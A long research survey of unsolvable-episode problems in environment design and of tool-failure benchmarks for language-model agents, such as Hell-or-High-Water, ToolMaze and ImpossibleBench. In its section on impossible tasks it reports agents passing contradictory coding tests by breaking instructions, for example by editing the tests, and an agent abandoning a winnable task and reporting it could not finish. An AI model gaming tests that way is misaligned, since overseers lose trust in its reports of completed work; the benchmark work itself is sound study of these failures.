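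Mead and colleagues start from the opposite complaint about PVL, that it rewards runs that went better than expected, when the hardest levels usually go worse. Their estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), looks for promising positions that the agent failed to use. Let P_j be the reward collected in the first *j* steps after some moment, plus the value function's prediction for the rest of the run, both discounted. Over *n* steps, the estimate is

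max(P_0, …, P_n) − P_n,

and MNA combines this over different values of *n* and averages it over the run. Suppose the predicted score starts at 0.2, rises to 0.7 when the agent finds a key, and drops to 0 when the agent runs out of time. Over the whole run, the estimate is 0.7. PVL with λ set to 1 would be zero.

The agent could be just as optimistic in an impossible maze, so the researchers set MNA to zero on any level the agent has never solved. This rule again discards solvable levels beyond the agent's current ability. In mazes with keys and locked doors, PLR did much better with MNA than with PVL or MaxMC. Selection by learnability also did poorly there, perhaps because it uses only the final outcome of each run. The best results came from combining MNA with a trained generator that builds the maze as the agent explores it. This combination took about four times as long to train.

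*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a level changes the agent instead of estimating regret. It runs the agent on a new level, makes a trial update to the network's weights, records how far the weights moved, and discards the update. The levels that move the weights furthest enter the buffer.

The argument for this score takes three steps. Let J(w) be the expected score on the level with weights *w*.

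1. For a small update, the improvement J(w_new) − J(w_old) is approximately ∇J · (w_new − w_old), where ∇J is the direction of steepest improvement.
2. If the update follows that direction with step size α, then w_new − w_old = α∇J.
3. Substituting for ∇J gives an improvement of about ‖w_new − w_old‖²/α, which is the level's score.

Yuan and colleagues present this only as motivation, because real training updates are more complicated. A squared distance is also never negative, so a misleading update after a lucky run counts as progress. An impossible level should score close to zero once the agent expects to fail there, since no attempt turns out better than another. Until then, unexpected failures may change the weights and give the level a positive score.

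On 12 test mazes, PACE agents succeeded 83% of the time on average, compared with 70% for PLR, the next best method. In Craftax they earned an average reward of 31.2. Agents trained on random levels earned 27.7, more than those trained with PLR or ACCEL, so choosing levels by a poor score can be worse than choosing them at random. The maze result probably overstates PACE's performance somewhat, because the researchers used the same 12 mazes to choose training settings. They also didn't compare PACE with choosing levels by learnability.

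### Irreducible regret

Even exact regret can mislead an adversary. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a T-shaped maze. The agent reaches a fork and can't see whether the goal is on the left or the right. It earns 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly.

The best achievable score is 1 in either version, because a policy built for that version would always turn the correct way. An agent that doesn't know which version it is in can only guess. If it flips a coin, it averages 0 in both versions and has a regret of 1 in each. If it always turns left, its regret is 0 in one version and 2 in the other. No policy can get its worst-case regret below 1.

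Suppose the adversary can also build ordinary mazes, where success earns at most 0.9 and failure earns 0. Regret on these mazes never exceeds 0.9, so an adversary that maximizes regret keeps choosing T-mazes, even if the agent can't solve any of the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The agent's worst-case regret is already as low as possible, so the training objective doesn't reward it for improving on ordinary mazes.

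*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) states the general rule that an agent's average regret over a set of levels is the sum of two parts. The first is how far its average score falls short of the best single policy for the whole set, and the second is the regret of that policy, which training cannot reduce. In the one-call example with two tools, an agent that never calls either has a regret of 1. If each tool is equally likely to be broken, training can remove only half of that.

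#### Fixing some behavior and moving on

Beukman and colleagues propose solving the problem in rounds.

1. Train the agent and the adversary as usual, until the worst-case regret stops falling.
2. Fix the agent's behavior in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary has chosen. A situation here means everything the agent has seen and done so far.
3. Remove those levels and let the adversary seek the highest regret among the rest. The agent may change its behavior only in situations that step 2 did not fix.
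4. Repeat until the adversary has used every level.

They prove that the final policy keeps the original guarantee on worst-case regret, and that no round increases the worst regret among the levels not yet used. In the example, the first round deals with the T-mazes, and later rounds train the agent on ordinary mazes.

Recalculating regret in each new situation would be simpler, but it can destroy the guarantee. Suppose an agent has to bet $100 on which of two levels it is in, after seeing a signal that is right 99% of the time. Following the signal earns $98 on average in either level, $2 less than an agent with full knowledge would earn. If the agent recalculated after seeing the signal and treated both levels as still possible, it would minimise its worst-case regret by flipping a coin, and its regret over the whole game would be $100.

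The researchers tested a practical version called ReMiDi, mostly against PLR with exact regret. In one game, the agent chose among 64 levers, only one of which was correct. The adversary could show or hide the answer, and hidden rounds had ten times the reward. PLR trained almost entirely on hidden rounds, and its agent did badly even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's agent was always right in visible rounds. When the answer was hidden, both agents were right about one time in 64, because no training method can improve on chance there.

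ReMiDi also did better in mazes and on four simulated walking robots. In one maze experiment, the adversary could blindfold the agent, and PLR trained almost entirely on levels where it did. The PLR agent still solved many of the test mazes, so stagnation doesn't always prevent learning.

Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to have high irreducible regret, and they say that irreducible regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that rough estimates such as PVL don't reliably find the levels with the highest regret, so more accurate estimates could make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier level, which is easy in a small deterministic maze but much harder with live software tools.

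### Levels that only an informed agent can win

Exact regret rules out levels that nobody can win, provided that all failures score the same. But it compares the agent with the best policy for that one level, so it only tests for the weaker sense of "solvable". A level that only an agent with advance knowledge of it can reliably win may keep a high regret forever.

Learnability doesn't solve this problem. An agent that chooses at random between the two tools succeeds half the time under either fault schedule, so both schedules get the maximum learnability of 0.25. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic levels, but that doesn't exclude this case, because the randomness comes from the agent's own guess.

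A reference solver that is given the fault schedule would pick the working tool every time, and the search would record a large, apparently fixable gap between the solver's performance and the agent's. A fairer reference solver gets only the same observations as the agent, and the search tests it on every schedule that looks the same when it chooses a tool. If the solver succeeds when the first tool is broken but fails when the second one is, its success may have been a lucky guess.

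## Hell-or-High-Water: disabling a tool when a second route exists

A reference solver has to win an episode to prove that it is winnable. A designer can avoid that step by building every task with two separate routes and breaking only one. Hell-or-High-Water, a benchmark released in August 2025, does this for language-model agents. The agent answers a question about a database by calling functions, and the benchmark disables the first useful function the agent tries but leaves the other route open.

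### Two routes from one query

The questions come from Spider, an older collection that pairs questions with queries in SQL, the standard database language. The benchmark uses queries that contain a subquery, a smaller query whose result the main query needs. In one example, the task is to find the employee numbers and salaries of everyone who reports to Shelley. The subquery looks up Shelley's employee number, and the main query finds the people whose manager has that number.

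A program turns this query into three functions.

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 987 | A manager's first name | Employee numbers and salaries of the people who report to that manager |
| 985 | An employee's first name | That employee's number |
| 986 | A list of managers' employee numbers | Employee numbers and salaries of the people who report to them |

The agent can call function 987 directly, or it can call 985 and pass the result to 986. In one recorded run, the model Qwen 2.5 had to use both routes:

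1. It searched the function library, found function 987 and called it with the name "Shelley".
2. The call failed, with a message that the function was unavailable and that the agent should try another.
3. The model read the documentation for function 986, which needs a manager's number that it didn't have.
4. Two more searches led it to function 985, which returned 205 for Shelley.
5. It called function 986 with 205 and got the answer, employee 206 with a salary of 8,300.

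The search tool kept listing function 987 after the failure, so the model had to keep track of which function was broken. If the model had started with function 985 instead, the benchmark would have disabled 985 and left 987 working.

The two routes have no function in common, so a single fault can't block both. Blocking both requires breaking at least two functions, 987 and either 985 or 986. More generally, if a task has *k* routes that share no function, at least one still works after any *k* − 1 functions break. This guarantee fails if the routes share a step that can break. Both routes here depend on the tools for searching the library and reading documentation, but the benchmark never breaks those.

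These episodes are solvable in the stronger sense if the agent can find both routes in the turns it has, like the earlier two-tool example with a clear error message and time for a second call. Choosing the fault in response to the agent's first attempt also avoids wasted runs, because a fault placed at random would often break a route the agent wasn't going to use.

Filtering left 413 questions. The designers expanded these to 922 by changing details, such as replacing Shelley with another name from the same column. They then reran the query to get each new answer. The test set contains 830 of the 922. Since many are variants of one another, they provide less evidence than 830 unrelated questions would. The library holds 4,450 functions, and no solution takes more than three steps.

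### What one disabled function costs

The functions have meaningless names, so an agent can't guess what they do. It has to search the library, which returns short descriptions of up to nine functions at a time. The designers tested five models, all of which are now old.

| Model | Accuracy without the fault | Accuracy with the fault | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42% |
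| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 64.1% | 35.3% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 42.3% | 23.3% | 45% |

Longer backup routes don't explain the losses. GPT-4o got 40% of questions right when the remaining route was a single call and 37% when it was a chain. Llama 3.1 got 15% right with a single call and 40% with a chain.

Some Spider questions are ambiguous. For instance, "elections" could mean national or regional ones. The designers therefore retested two models with clarifying details in the prompt. Each still lost about a third of its accuracy when a function failed, with Qwen 2.5 falling from 71.1% to 47.7% and Llama 3.3 from 54.2% to 36.5%. Ambiguity may explain part of Qwen's original loss, but not most of it.

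### When the second route is hard to find

The construction guarantees that a second route exists, but the agent still has to find it among thousands of functions. Suppose an agent never gives up after an error, and its searches find each route independently with probability *q*. Without a fault, it needs to find at least one route, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)². With the fault, it needs to find both, which happens with probability *q*². If *q* is 0.4, its accuracy falls from 64% to 16%, even though nothing is wrong with how it responds to errors.

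Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 also scored 64% without the fault but fell only to 39% and 35%. The independence assumption is therefore too pessimistic, probably because one search often returns functions from both routes. Even so, difficulty in searching could cause a loss as large as the one observed.

The fault-free condition only partly controls for this, because it measures how hard it is to find one route rather than two. Hell-or-High-Water therefore also includes a version without a search tool, in which the prompt lists every function the agent needs plus a varying number of irrelevant ones (distractors). When the list contained only the three relevant functions, disabling one made little difference to Qwen 2.5. With about 80 distractors, its accuracy under the fault fell below 40%, close to its result with search.

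Gemini's errors changed in a similar way. It failed 211 times with three functions in view and 510 times with 81. If both counts cover the full test set, its accuracy fell from about 75% to 39%. In about 70% of the additional failures, Gemini never used a correct function that was in its prompt. These models could usually switch routes when the alternative was obvious, but they often failed to find it in a long list.

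In the version with search, the correct function never appeared in the search results in 53–66% of failures, depending on the model. The fault didn't necessarily cause all of those failures, since Gemini, for example, got 29% of questions wrong even when every function worked. To separate the causes, a tester could rerun each failed episode and show the agent only the functions for the surviving route. If the agent then succeeds, it can carry out the backup plan but has trouble finding it.

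Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) used hints for a similar purpose in *Beyond Function Calling*. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks with faults such as timeouts, renamed fields and conflicting sources. They ran a program that tried the intended recovery path for each candidate task, rather than rely on a two-route construction. Of 1,250 candidates, 1,142 passed this check. They inspected the rest by hand and repaired or removed them.

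On a sample of 200 tasks, giving agents that had failed a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points across five models, whereas ten extra rounds without an explanation added only 3.5 to 11.5. Most failures on that benchmark evidently came from agents not recognizing the fault. Hell-or-High-Water's error message already identifies the fault, so an equivalent hint there would have to name the second route.

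### Larger and newer models

Hell-or-High-Water also compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four of Qwen 2.5. Larger models were generally more accurate, but no more resilient to the fault. *When Tools Fail*, which introduced the ToolMaze benchmark, reports that fault tolerance improved with model size 3.66 times more slowly than ordinary task performance.

Results for newer models are mixed. On ToolBench-X, GPT-5.4 solved 45% of tasks, compared with 36% for GPT-4o, and the best of the 12 models solved 51%. But in a small test in Gupta's *AgentFaultBench* (2026), OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Claude completed every recoverable case that had a result. Agents in that test had to create an issue and a report in GitLab, a system for managing software projects, while some of their requests failed.

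Gupta's tasks were easier because the prompt supplied the exact text to enter, and recovery mostly meant waiting, retrying or checking whether an earlier request had gone through. Current models can evidently handle such faults with a small set of tools, but this doesn't show how well they would find a second route in a library of 4,450 functions.

### Episodes with no route left

In a separate condition, Hell-or-High-Water gave agents only distractors, so no combination of functions could answer the question. The agents got no error message saying the task was impossible, so they had to work that out from what the available functions did. Ideally, an agent would notice and stop. Llama 3.3 often gave up before its turns ran out, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying.

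An unwinnable episode is useful here because the tester labels it as unwinnable and scores something other than task completion. Without the label, it only makes an agent look worse. In Gupta's main experiment, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 142 of 216 runs (66%) with a neutral reminder. In 36 of the 216 runs, the test deliberately revoked a permission the agent needed. Gupta kept these blocked runs in the total but labeled them, so a reader can work out that the model succeeded in 79% of the winnable runs.

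A labeled impossible task can also expose cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions, which took priority. An agent could then pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by editing the tests. GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks in one set, but only 9% when it had an explicit way to flag a problem and stop. The same option lowered the pass rate of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

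Testers also have to check that their labels are correct. Zhong and colleagues altered tests on real software projects to make tasks impossible, but found that 8.8% of one type could still be passed with either the original solution or no change at all. They removed those tasks. Similarly, if an agent answered a question correctly using only distractors, it might have guessed, or one of the supposed distractors might have been useful.

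A score for stopping means little unless the same agent also attempts solvable tasks, because an agent that always quits would get full marks on the impossible ones. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each solvable task with a nearly identical one in which the agent should stop, and gives credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always stops or never stops scores zero. An agent that ignores the difference and proceeds with probability *a* gets both right with probability *a*(1 − *a*), which is at most 25%.

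One category covers tool failures that leave no alternative. GPT-5.5 scored highest in this category, with 76% of pairs correct, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored lowest, with 25%. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored 62%. GPT-5 stopped correctly in every pair whose solvable version it had completed, so it lost points only by failing solvable tasks. GPT-4o stopped correctly in only 81% of such pairs.

Newer models don't always stop more reliably. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary tool from tasks and asked models to write plans for them. GPT-5 recognized that the task was infeasible 75% of the time, GPT-4o 30%, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16%.

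Encouraging agents to stop can also make them abandon winnable tasks. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained agents on episodes with every route blocked but didn't reward stopping. Gupta's results suggest this concern is reasonable. One set of advice listed the unfinished steps and told agents to report the task as incomplete if any required step remained blocked. In 20 cases, GPT-4o mini failed with this advice but succeeded with the neutral reminder. In all 20, a rate limit had blocked further requests for one or five seconds. The model could have continued by waiting and trying again, but it made no further tool calls and reported that it couldn't finish. Gupta notes that another part of the advice may have caused this.

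## ToolMaze: limiting faults within each group of alternative tools

Hell-or-High-Water guarantees a second route by building two into every task. *When Tools Fail* introduced the ToolMaze benchmark in June 2026. ToolMaze applies the same idea to longer tasks, some with several groups of interchangeable tools, and adds silent faults and faults that clear after one call. It also includes tasks with no second route, where the agent can only stop if a fault is permanent.

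### Building the graph before the request

ToolMaze's designers wrote 270 simulated tools, modeled on real services for travel, shopping, finance, office work and home automation. They also recorded which tools, or sequences of tools, can replace each other. Tasks are built in four steps:

1. A language model picks tools and links them into a directed acyclic graph, a diagram without loops in which arrows show whose output feeds which later tool. A program checks the structure, and a second model rejects senseless links, such as a weather report fed into a stock-price lookup.
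2. A program lists every valid route through the graph and makes the shortest one the default.
3. A language model writes a request that calls for those steps, for example from an investor who wants Apple's share price in euros.
4. Another model reconstructs the graph from the request alone. The designers keep the task only if the two graphs match.

ToolMaze lists the possible routes before the request is written, so the tester doesn't have to guess every way of satisfying it. The list is only as good as the record of substitute tools. If the record omits a substitute, the scorer could reject a valid solution. Including a false substitute is worse, because the tester would then count on a route that doesn't work.

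The tasks have four levels of structure, with 100 tasks at each.

| Level | Structure | Average number of routes | Average length in tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | One chain with no alternatives | 1 | 5.3 |
| C2 | One tool can be swapped for another tool, or for several used in sequence | 2 | 5.8 |
| C3 | One chain of tools can be swapped for a different chain | 2 | 6.7 |
| C4 | Two or more groups of alternatives in one task | 6 | 11.0 |

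Each task runs once without faults and once with each of four fault types. An explicit fault returns an error message. A silent fault returns correctly formatted data that common sense should reject, such as a negative price, or Tokyo's weather when the agent asked about Beijing. Either kind can be transient, affecting only the first call to the tool, or permanent, affecting every call.

An agent should retry after a transient fault and look for an alternative after a permanent one. Explicit errors usually indicate the type of fault, as in "Service Temporarily Unavailable" or "Tool Permanently Removed". After a silent fault, the agent has to call the tool again to find out which type it is.

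### One fault per group

Suppose a task needs a weather forecast, which the agent can get from service A or service B. A tester who wants to inject a permanent fault could place it in several ways.

| Rule | If the agent calls A first | If the agent calls B first |
|---|---|---|
| Always break A | It meets the fault and can switch to B | It never meets the fault |
| Break both | No route is left | No route is left |
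| Break whichever it calls first | It meets the fault and can switch to B | It meets the fault and can switch to A |

ToolMaze uses the last rule, as Hell-or-High-Water does. Its fault engine assigns the fault to a group of tools, gives it to whichever tool in the group the agent calls first, and then blocks further faults in that group.

In C4 tasks, the rule applies to each group separately, so an agent may face two or more faults in one episode. If the groups contain *k*₁, *k*₂, …, *k*ₘ alternatives, the task has *k*₁ × *k*₂ × … × *k*ₘ routes. One permanent fault in each group leaves (*k*₁ − 1) × (*k*₂ − 1) × … × (*k*ₘ − 1) routes, which is at least one if every group has at least two alternatives. For example, a task with a group of two and a group of three has six routes, and one permanent fault in each group leaves two.

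A cap of two faults per episode wouldn't give this guarantee, because the adversary could place both in the group of two, and that pair is a breaking set. Allowing only one fault per group rules out breaking sets if two conditions hold. First, alternatives in a group must not share a tool, and the designers' instructions for C3 tasks warn against such sharing. Second, the steps outside the groups must keep working, and in C2 to C4 tasks the engine places faults only inside groups.

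An agent that notices the fault can handle every permitted schedule the same way, by retrying and then switching to an alternative tool. These episodes are therefore solvable in the stronger sense, provided the agent finds the alternative within its 25-step limit.

The rule can still give two agents unequal tasks. In some C2 groups, one tool does the same work as a sequence of several others. An agent that starts with the single tool has to recover through the sequence, while an agent that starts with the sequence can recover in one call.

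### When there is no alternative

In a C1 task, a permanent fault makes the requested outcome impossible. ToolMaze keeps these episodes, but to pass, the agent must instead recognize that it can't continue and stop without calling the tools that come after the broken one. In one example, a date-conversion tool returned corrupted data on every call. One agent noticed the corruption and stopped, so it passed. Another noticed it too but failed because it went on to call a later tool.

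Each of these episodes has a solvable counterpart, as in AgentAbstain's pairs. The counterpart uses the same task with a transient fault, so an agent that stops at the first error fails it.

This scoring has a weakness because ToolMaze's ordinary prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the request and never mentions stopping. A second prompt warns that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and tells the agent to check whether results make sense and to stop and report the problem if no available approach works. On C1 tasks with an explicit permanent fault, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 9% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 60% with the warning. The lower figure reflects the instructions at least as much as the model's ability to recognize a dead end.

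The scoring may also be looser than the stated rule. One published example of success is an agent that halted in a C2 task, where a second route should have been available.

### Success, recovery and cost

ToolMaze reports three measures:

- **Success rate** is the share of all episodes that end in success, including correct stops.
- **Recovery rate** covers only episodes in which the agent met the fault. It is the share in which the agent responded properly, by retrying, switching or stopping, whether or not it went on to finish the task.
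- **Recovery cost** measures wasted tool calls. Let *c* be the number of calls the agent made from the first faulty response to the end, and *c*\* the smallest number that would have been enough. A successful episode costs 1 − *c*\*/max(*c*, *c*\*), so an agent that used five calls where four would do has a cost of 0.2. A failed episode costs 1.

The average cost counts episodes in which the agent never encountered the fault as zero. An agent that often fails before it reaches the faulty tool can therefore have a low average cost. With explicit transient faults and the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B failed 57.75% of its episodes but had an average cost of 31.57%. Since every failure after encountering the fault counts as 1, at least 26% of its episodes must have failed without the agent encountering the fault.

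This distorts the ranking by overall score, which is the average of the success rate, the recovery rate and 100% minus the cost. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B scored 31.6 overall and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 27.4, although Qwen succeeded in 22% of all episodes and Claude in 33%. The success rates are easier to interpret.

### Results with and without a warning

The table below combines results from *When Tools Fail* with fuller figures for GPT-5.5 from *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). All columns except the last show success rates with the ordinary prompt.

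| Model | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent | Average of the four | Same average with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.75% | 6.0% | 21.9% | 42.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75% | 60.0% | 32.5% | 8.0% | 8.5% | 27.3% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25% | 59.75% | 30.0% | 6.75% | 9.0% | 26.4% | 46.3% |
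| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 67.25% | 26.75% | 16.75% | 14.0% | 31.2% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.75% | 68.0% | 34.75% | 12.0% | 9.75% | 31.1% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 42.25% | 18.75% | 3.25% | 2.25% | 16.6% | 22.1% |

Claude had the highest success rate of these models without faults but the second lowest with them. Much of the drop came from not retrying. On C1 tasks with an explicit transient fault, where a second call would have worked, Claude succeeded only 36% of the time. The warning raised that to 80%. Across all levels, it raised Claude's success under this fault to 75.5%, almost the same as without a fault, so Claude's trouble with explicit transient faults was mostly due to its instructions.

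Even with the warning, the average recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower for silent faults than for explicit ones. Under silent transient faults, the warning raised Gemini's success rate from 6.75% to 43.25%, but GLM-5.1's rose only from 8% to 14.75%. The warning mentions failures, suggests other combinations of tools and permits stopping, and these results don't show which of these helped.

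The averages for permanent faults also combine two skills, because a model succeeds by stopping in C1 tasks and by switching tools in the others. Under explicit permanent faults with the ordinary prompt, Claude succeeded in 6% of C1 tasks, 55% of C2 tasks, 23% of C3 tasks and 24% of C4 tasks. Leaving out C1 raises its average from 27% to 34%. Most models did best on C2, where recovery takes a single substitution.

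#### An open route that agents don't take

In the C3 and C4 results, agents usually failed even though a route was always open. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tested whether pointing out the route would help. They gave four models the warning prompt on 80 C3 and C4 tasks with silent faults. They also wrote a program that learned regularities from fault-free runs of other tasks, such as prices always being positive. When a tool result broke one, the program added a note naming the problem and listing other tools the agent could use.

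The notes raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate comparison on two DeepSeek models, Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list of tools but kept the rest of the note, and completion fell to about its level without a note. Restoring the list added 11.4 points. Telling these agents that a result was wrong did not measurably help unless the note also listed the alternative tools.

More than 70% of episodes still failed with the full notes. Like any limit on faults, the one-per-group rule ensures only that a task is possible. A failure may be due as much to long tasks and poor planning as to the fault.

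### Does recovery improve with model size?

*When Tools Fail* compares six models with published weights. For each tenfold increase in parameters, success without faults rose by 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate by only 4.88, a ratio the paper gives as 3.66.

The evidence for this ratio is weak. Three of the six models are Qwen models with 27, 35 and 397 billion parameters, and with the ordinary prompt all three succeeded about 42% of the time without faults. The upward trend comes from the other three models, which differ from Qwen in much more than size. Yang and colleagues later ran smaller Qwen3.5 models on ToolMaze, and without faults the 4-billion-parameter version succeeded 57% of the time and the 9-billion version 65%. Differences in how the two groups ran the models may explain part of the gap, but a trend line through six models is unreliable when the 9-billion version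 scores over 20 points higher than the 397-billion one.

Silent faults probably also flatten the recovery trend. They make up half of the fault types, and with the ordinary prompt nearly every model recovers from fewer than one in five silent faults, which leaves little room for recovery to vary with model size.

Yang and colleagues also trained the small models on 2,095 example runs from outside ToolMaze in which something changed partway through the task, such as another customer taking the last hotel room. Average success under faults rose from 12% to 22% for the 2-billion-parameter model, from 21% to 25% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 28% for the 9-billion-parameter model. Silent faults remained difficult. The researchers suggest this may be because the training examples contained nothing like them.

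### A silent fault that lasts two calls

ToolMaze's transient faults always last one call, so an agent could beat the silent ones without noticing anything wrong, by making every call twice and ignoring the first answer. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested this strategy, which they call blind retry, in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. They then changed one line of ToolMaze's code so that the silent transient fault lasted two calls.

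The researchers compared three setups on 180 tasks with seven open-weight models. All three included a checklist for inspecting results and the notes from Outcome Monitors. The first added nothing else. The second added the researchers' own method, SilentGuard, which repeats a call once if the result fails a check. The third added blind retry, which repeats every call and shows the agent only the second result.

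| Setup | Fault lasts one call | Fault lasts two calls | Fault never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic retry | 39.9% | 32.5% | 25.6% |
| One retry after a failed check (SilentGuard) | 47.6% | 46.4% | 24.4% |
| Blind retry | 60.4% | 56.0% | 27.0% |

With a one-call fault, blind retry succeeded at least as often as it did with no faults (54.2%), so the test in effect no longer contained a fault.

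Dip and colleagues had predicted in writing that a two-call fault would cancel this advantage, leaving blind retry within five points of the setup with no automatic retry. Instead, blind retry lost 4.4 points and was still 23.5 points ahead of that setup, and SilentGuard lost about one point.

Counting the calls suggests why. When a fault lasts two calls, the agent's first request under blind retry uses up both, and the agent sees a wrong answer. The fault is then over, so a second request gets a correct answer. Without automatic retries, the agent would have to ask three times. In general, if a fault lasts *n* calls, an agent without retries gets its first correct answer on request *n* + 1, and an agent with blind retry gets it on request ⌊*n*/2⌋ + 1. SilentGuard also needs two requests for a two-call fault, as long as its check catches the problem. The extra faulty call means that a single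 re-check isn't enough and the agent has to ask again, but by then it has a warning.

The advantage disappeared only when the fault was permanent. Dip and colleagues found the same with real public services that ignore a misspelled search filter every time. When the documentation had one filter name wrong, agents reported a wrong count 89.8% of the time with no protection and 89.5% with blind retry. Retrying can also do harm by repeating actions such as bookings, payments and messages. In ToolMaze, blind retry repeated such actions 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

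A tester who used only one-call faults would therefore rank blind retry far ahead of methods that try to detect errors, and could not tell that blind retry detects nothing. Training would make this worse, because every fault lasts one call and an agent rewarded on thousands of such episodes could learn to discard the first answer.

The one-per-group rule has its own patterns that an agent could learn. Once one tool in a group has failed, the others never do, so the agent might come to trust the second tool without checking its output. Keidar and Marzullo described the same mistake in consensus protocols that assume no more failures will come after the first *t*. The fault also hits the first tool the agent calls in a group, so a C3 chain never breaks halfway through, after some of its steps have taken effect.

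A tester can vary these details and still keep the task solvable. In a group of three tools, the engine could sometimes break two. In a group of two, it could give the surviving tool a transient fault. Transient faults can also vary in length, as long as the agent has enough steps to outlast them. If an 11-call task has a limit of 25 steps and the final answer takes one, the agent has 13 spare steps, enough to outlast two faults of up to six calls each.

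## Agent-Reflex and AdvSim2Real: discarding hopeless episodes in training

ToolMaze lists every route through each task, so its fault engine can always leave one open. Training uses thousands of tasks, often without such a list, and many training programs make tool calls fail at random, which leaves some episodes unsolvable. Two projects from October 2026 address this problem. Agent-Reflex keeps a task with injected faults only if a recovery can be verified. AdvSim2Real instead shapes the rewards of the models that create its tasks and interference, so that they gain nothing from tasks the agent always fails.

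### What a random fault rate does to long tasks

Suppose each tool call fails independently with probability 0.2, and the agent may try each call up to three times. All three attempts fail with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. A task that needs *n* calls fails if any one of them uses up its attempts, so the probability that the task fails rises with *n* and equals 1 − (1 − 0.008)^*n*.

| Attempts allowed per call | Chance of losing a 10-call task | Chance of losing a 30-call task |
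|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 34% | 71% |
| 3 | 8% | 21% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% |

These losses are due to chance alone, since they assume an agent that makes no mistakes. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies its fault rate at each tool step, so longer tasks are more likely to meet a fault. At its highest rate, 0.5, an agent with three attempts per call would lose 74% of 10-call tasks by chance. Its schedules come from fixed seeds, so a tester could rerun a suspicious one to check whether success was possible. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also draws faults at random for each call, at a level of 0.2, and its injection procedure has no cap. It runs only two trials per configuration, so a tester could easily mistake bad luck for a weak agent.

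A fault budget removes this problem. In Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues make each call fail with probability 0.4, which they describe as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real failure rates. The injector stops after five random faults in an episode and never makes the same tool fail more than twice in a row, so an agent that keeps trying a tool succeeds by the third call. Episodes without faults took about 12 steps on average and the limit was 25, so there is usually room to repeat five failed calls. Without the two caps, an agent with three attempts per call would fail 48% of tasks that need 10 calls.

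In Bench2Robust, retrying after an explicit error is also safe because the failed call never runs. But a request to a real service may time out after taking effect.

Chen and colleagues tried three budgets on 402 customer-service tasks kept out of training. The trained agent in this table also had a "memory" in its prompt, which listed alternative tools, recovery rules and each error's recovery rate in earlier episodes.

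| Most random faults per episode | Most in a row on one tool | Success, untrained agent | Success, trained agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 23.9% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 21.6% | 43.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 21.9% | 41.8% |

The budget made little difference to the untrained agent, perhaps because it often gave up at the first error, before extra faults could affect it. In one recorded run, it handed the customer to a human after a single garbled reply.

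Most of the improvement came from the memory. With the middle budget, reinforcement learning alone raised the success rate, averaged over five runs, from 20.1% to 26.4%. The memory alone raised it to 36.9%, and the two together to 40.8%.

Such controls seem rare in training. PALADIN, another 2026 method, trains agents on recoveries from injected faults, but according to Chen and colleagues, it doesn't control whether an episode is solvable.

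### How Agent-Reflex checks for a recovery

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the faults in *Agent-Reflex* from real errors. They ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool returns, of which 24,510 (14%) were errors. A language model sorted the errors into eight families.

| Family | Share of errors | Suggested recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Server unavailable | 33.6% | Wait and retry, then switch to another server |
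| Permission or login | 17.9% | Renew the login, ask for access or hand over |
| Timeout | 14.7% | Check whether the action took effect, then retry |
| Resource missing | 10.5% | Check the identifier or search for the item |
| Invalid argument | 10.2% | Correct the request |
| General execution error | 8.3% | Read the message before choosing a response |
| Rate limit | 4.5% | Wait, or combine requests |
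| Network connection | 0.3% | Retry |

They then built 557 simulated services modeled on real ones, each with a database, working tools and 60 tasks. A program called a verifier checks whether an agent has completed a task. The injector replaces each tool reply with an error with probability 0.2. It chooses evenly among the eight families so that agents also practice on the rare ones.

This independence makes some of the faults unrealistic. A real permission error usually lasts until somebody grants access, but an injected one has an 80% chance of disappearing by the next call. An agent could learn from this to repeat a forbidden request, a response that the researchers describe as insufficient in their table.

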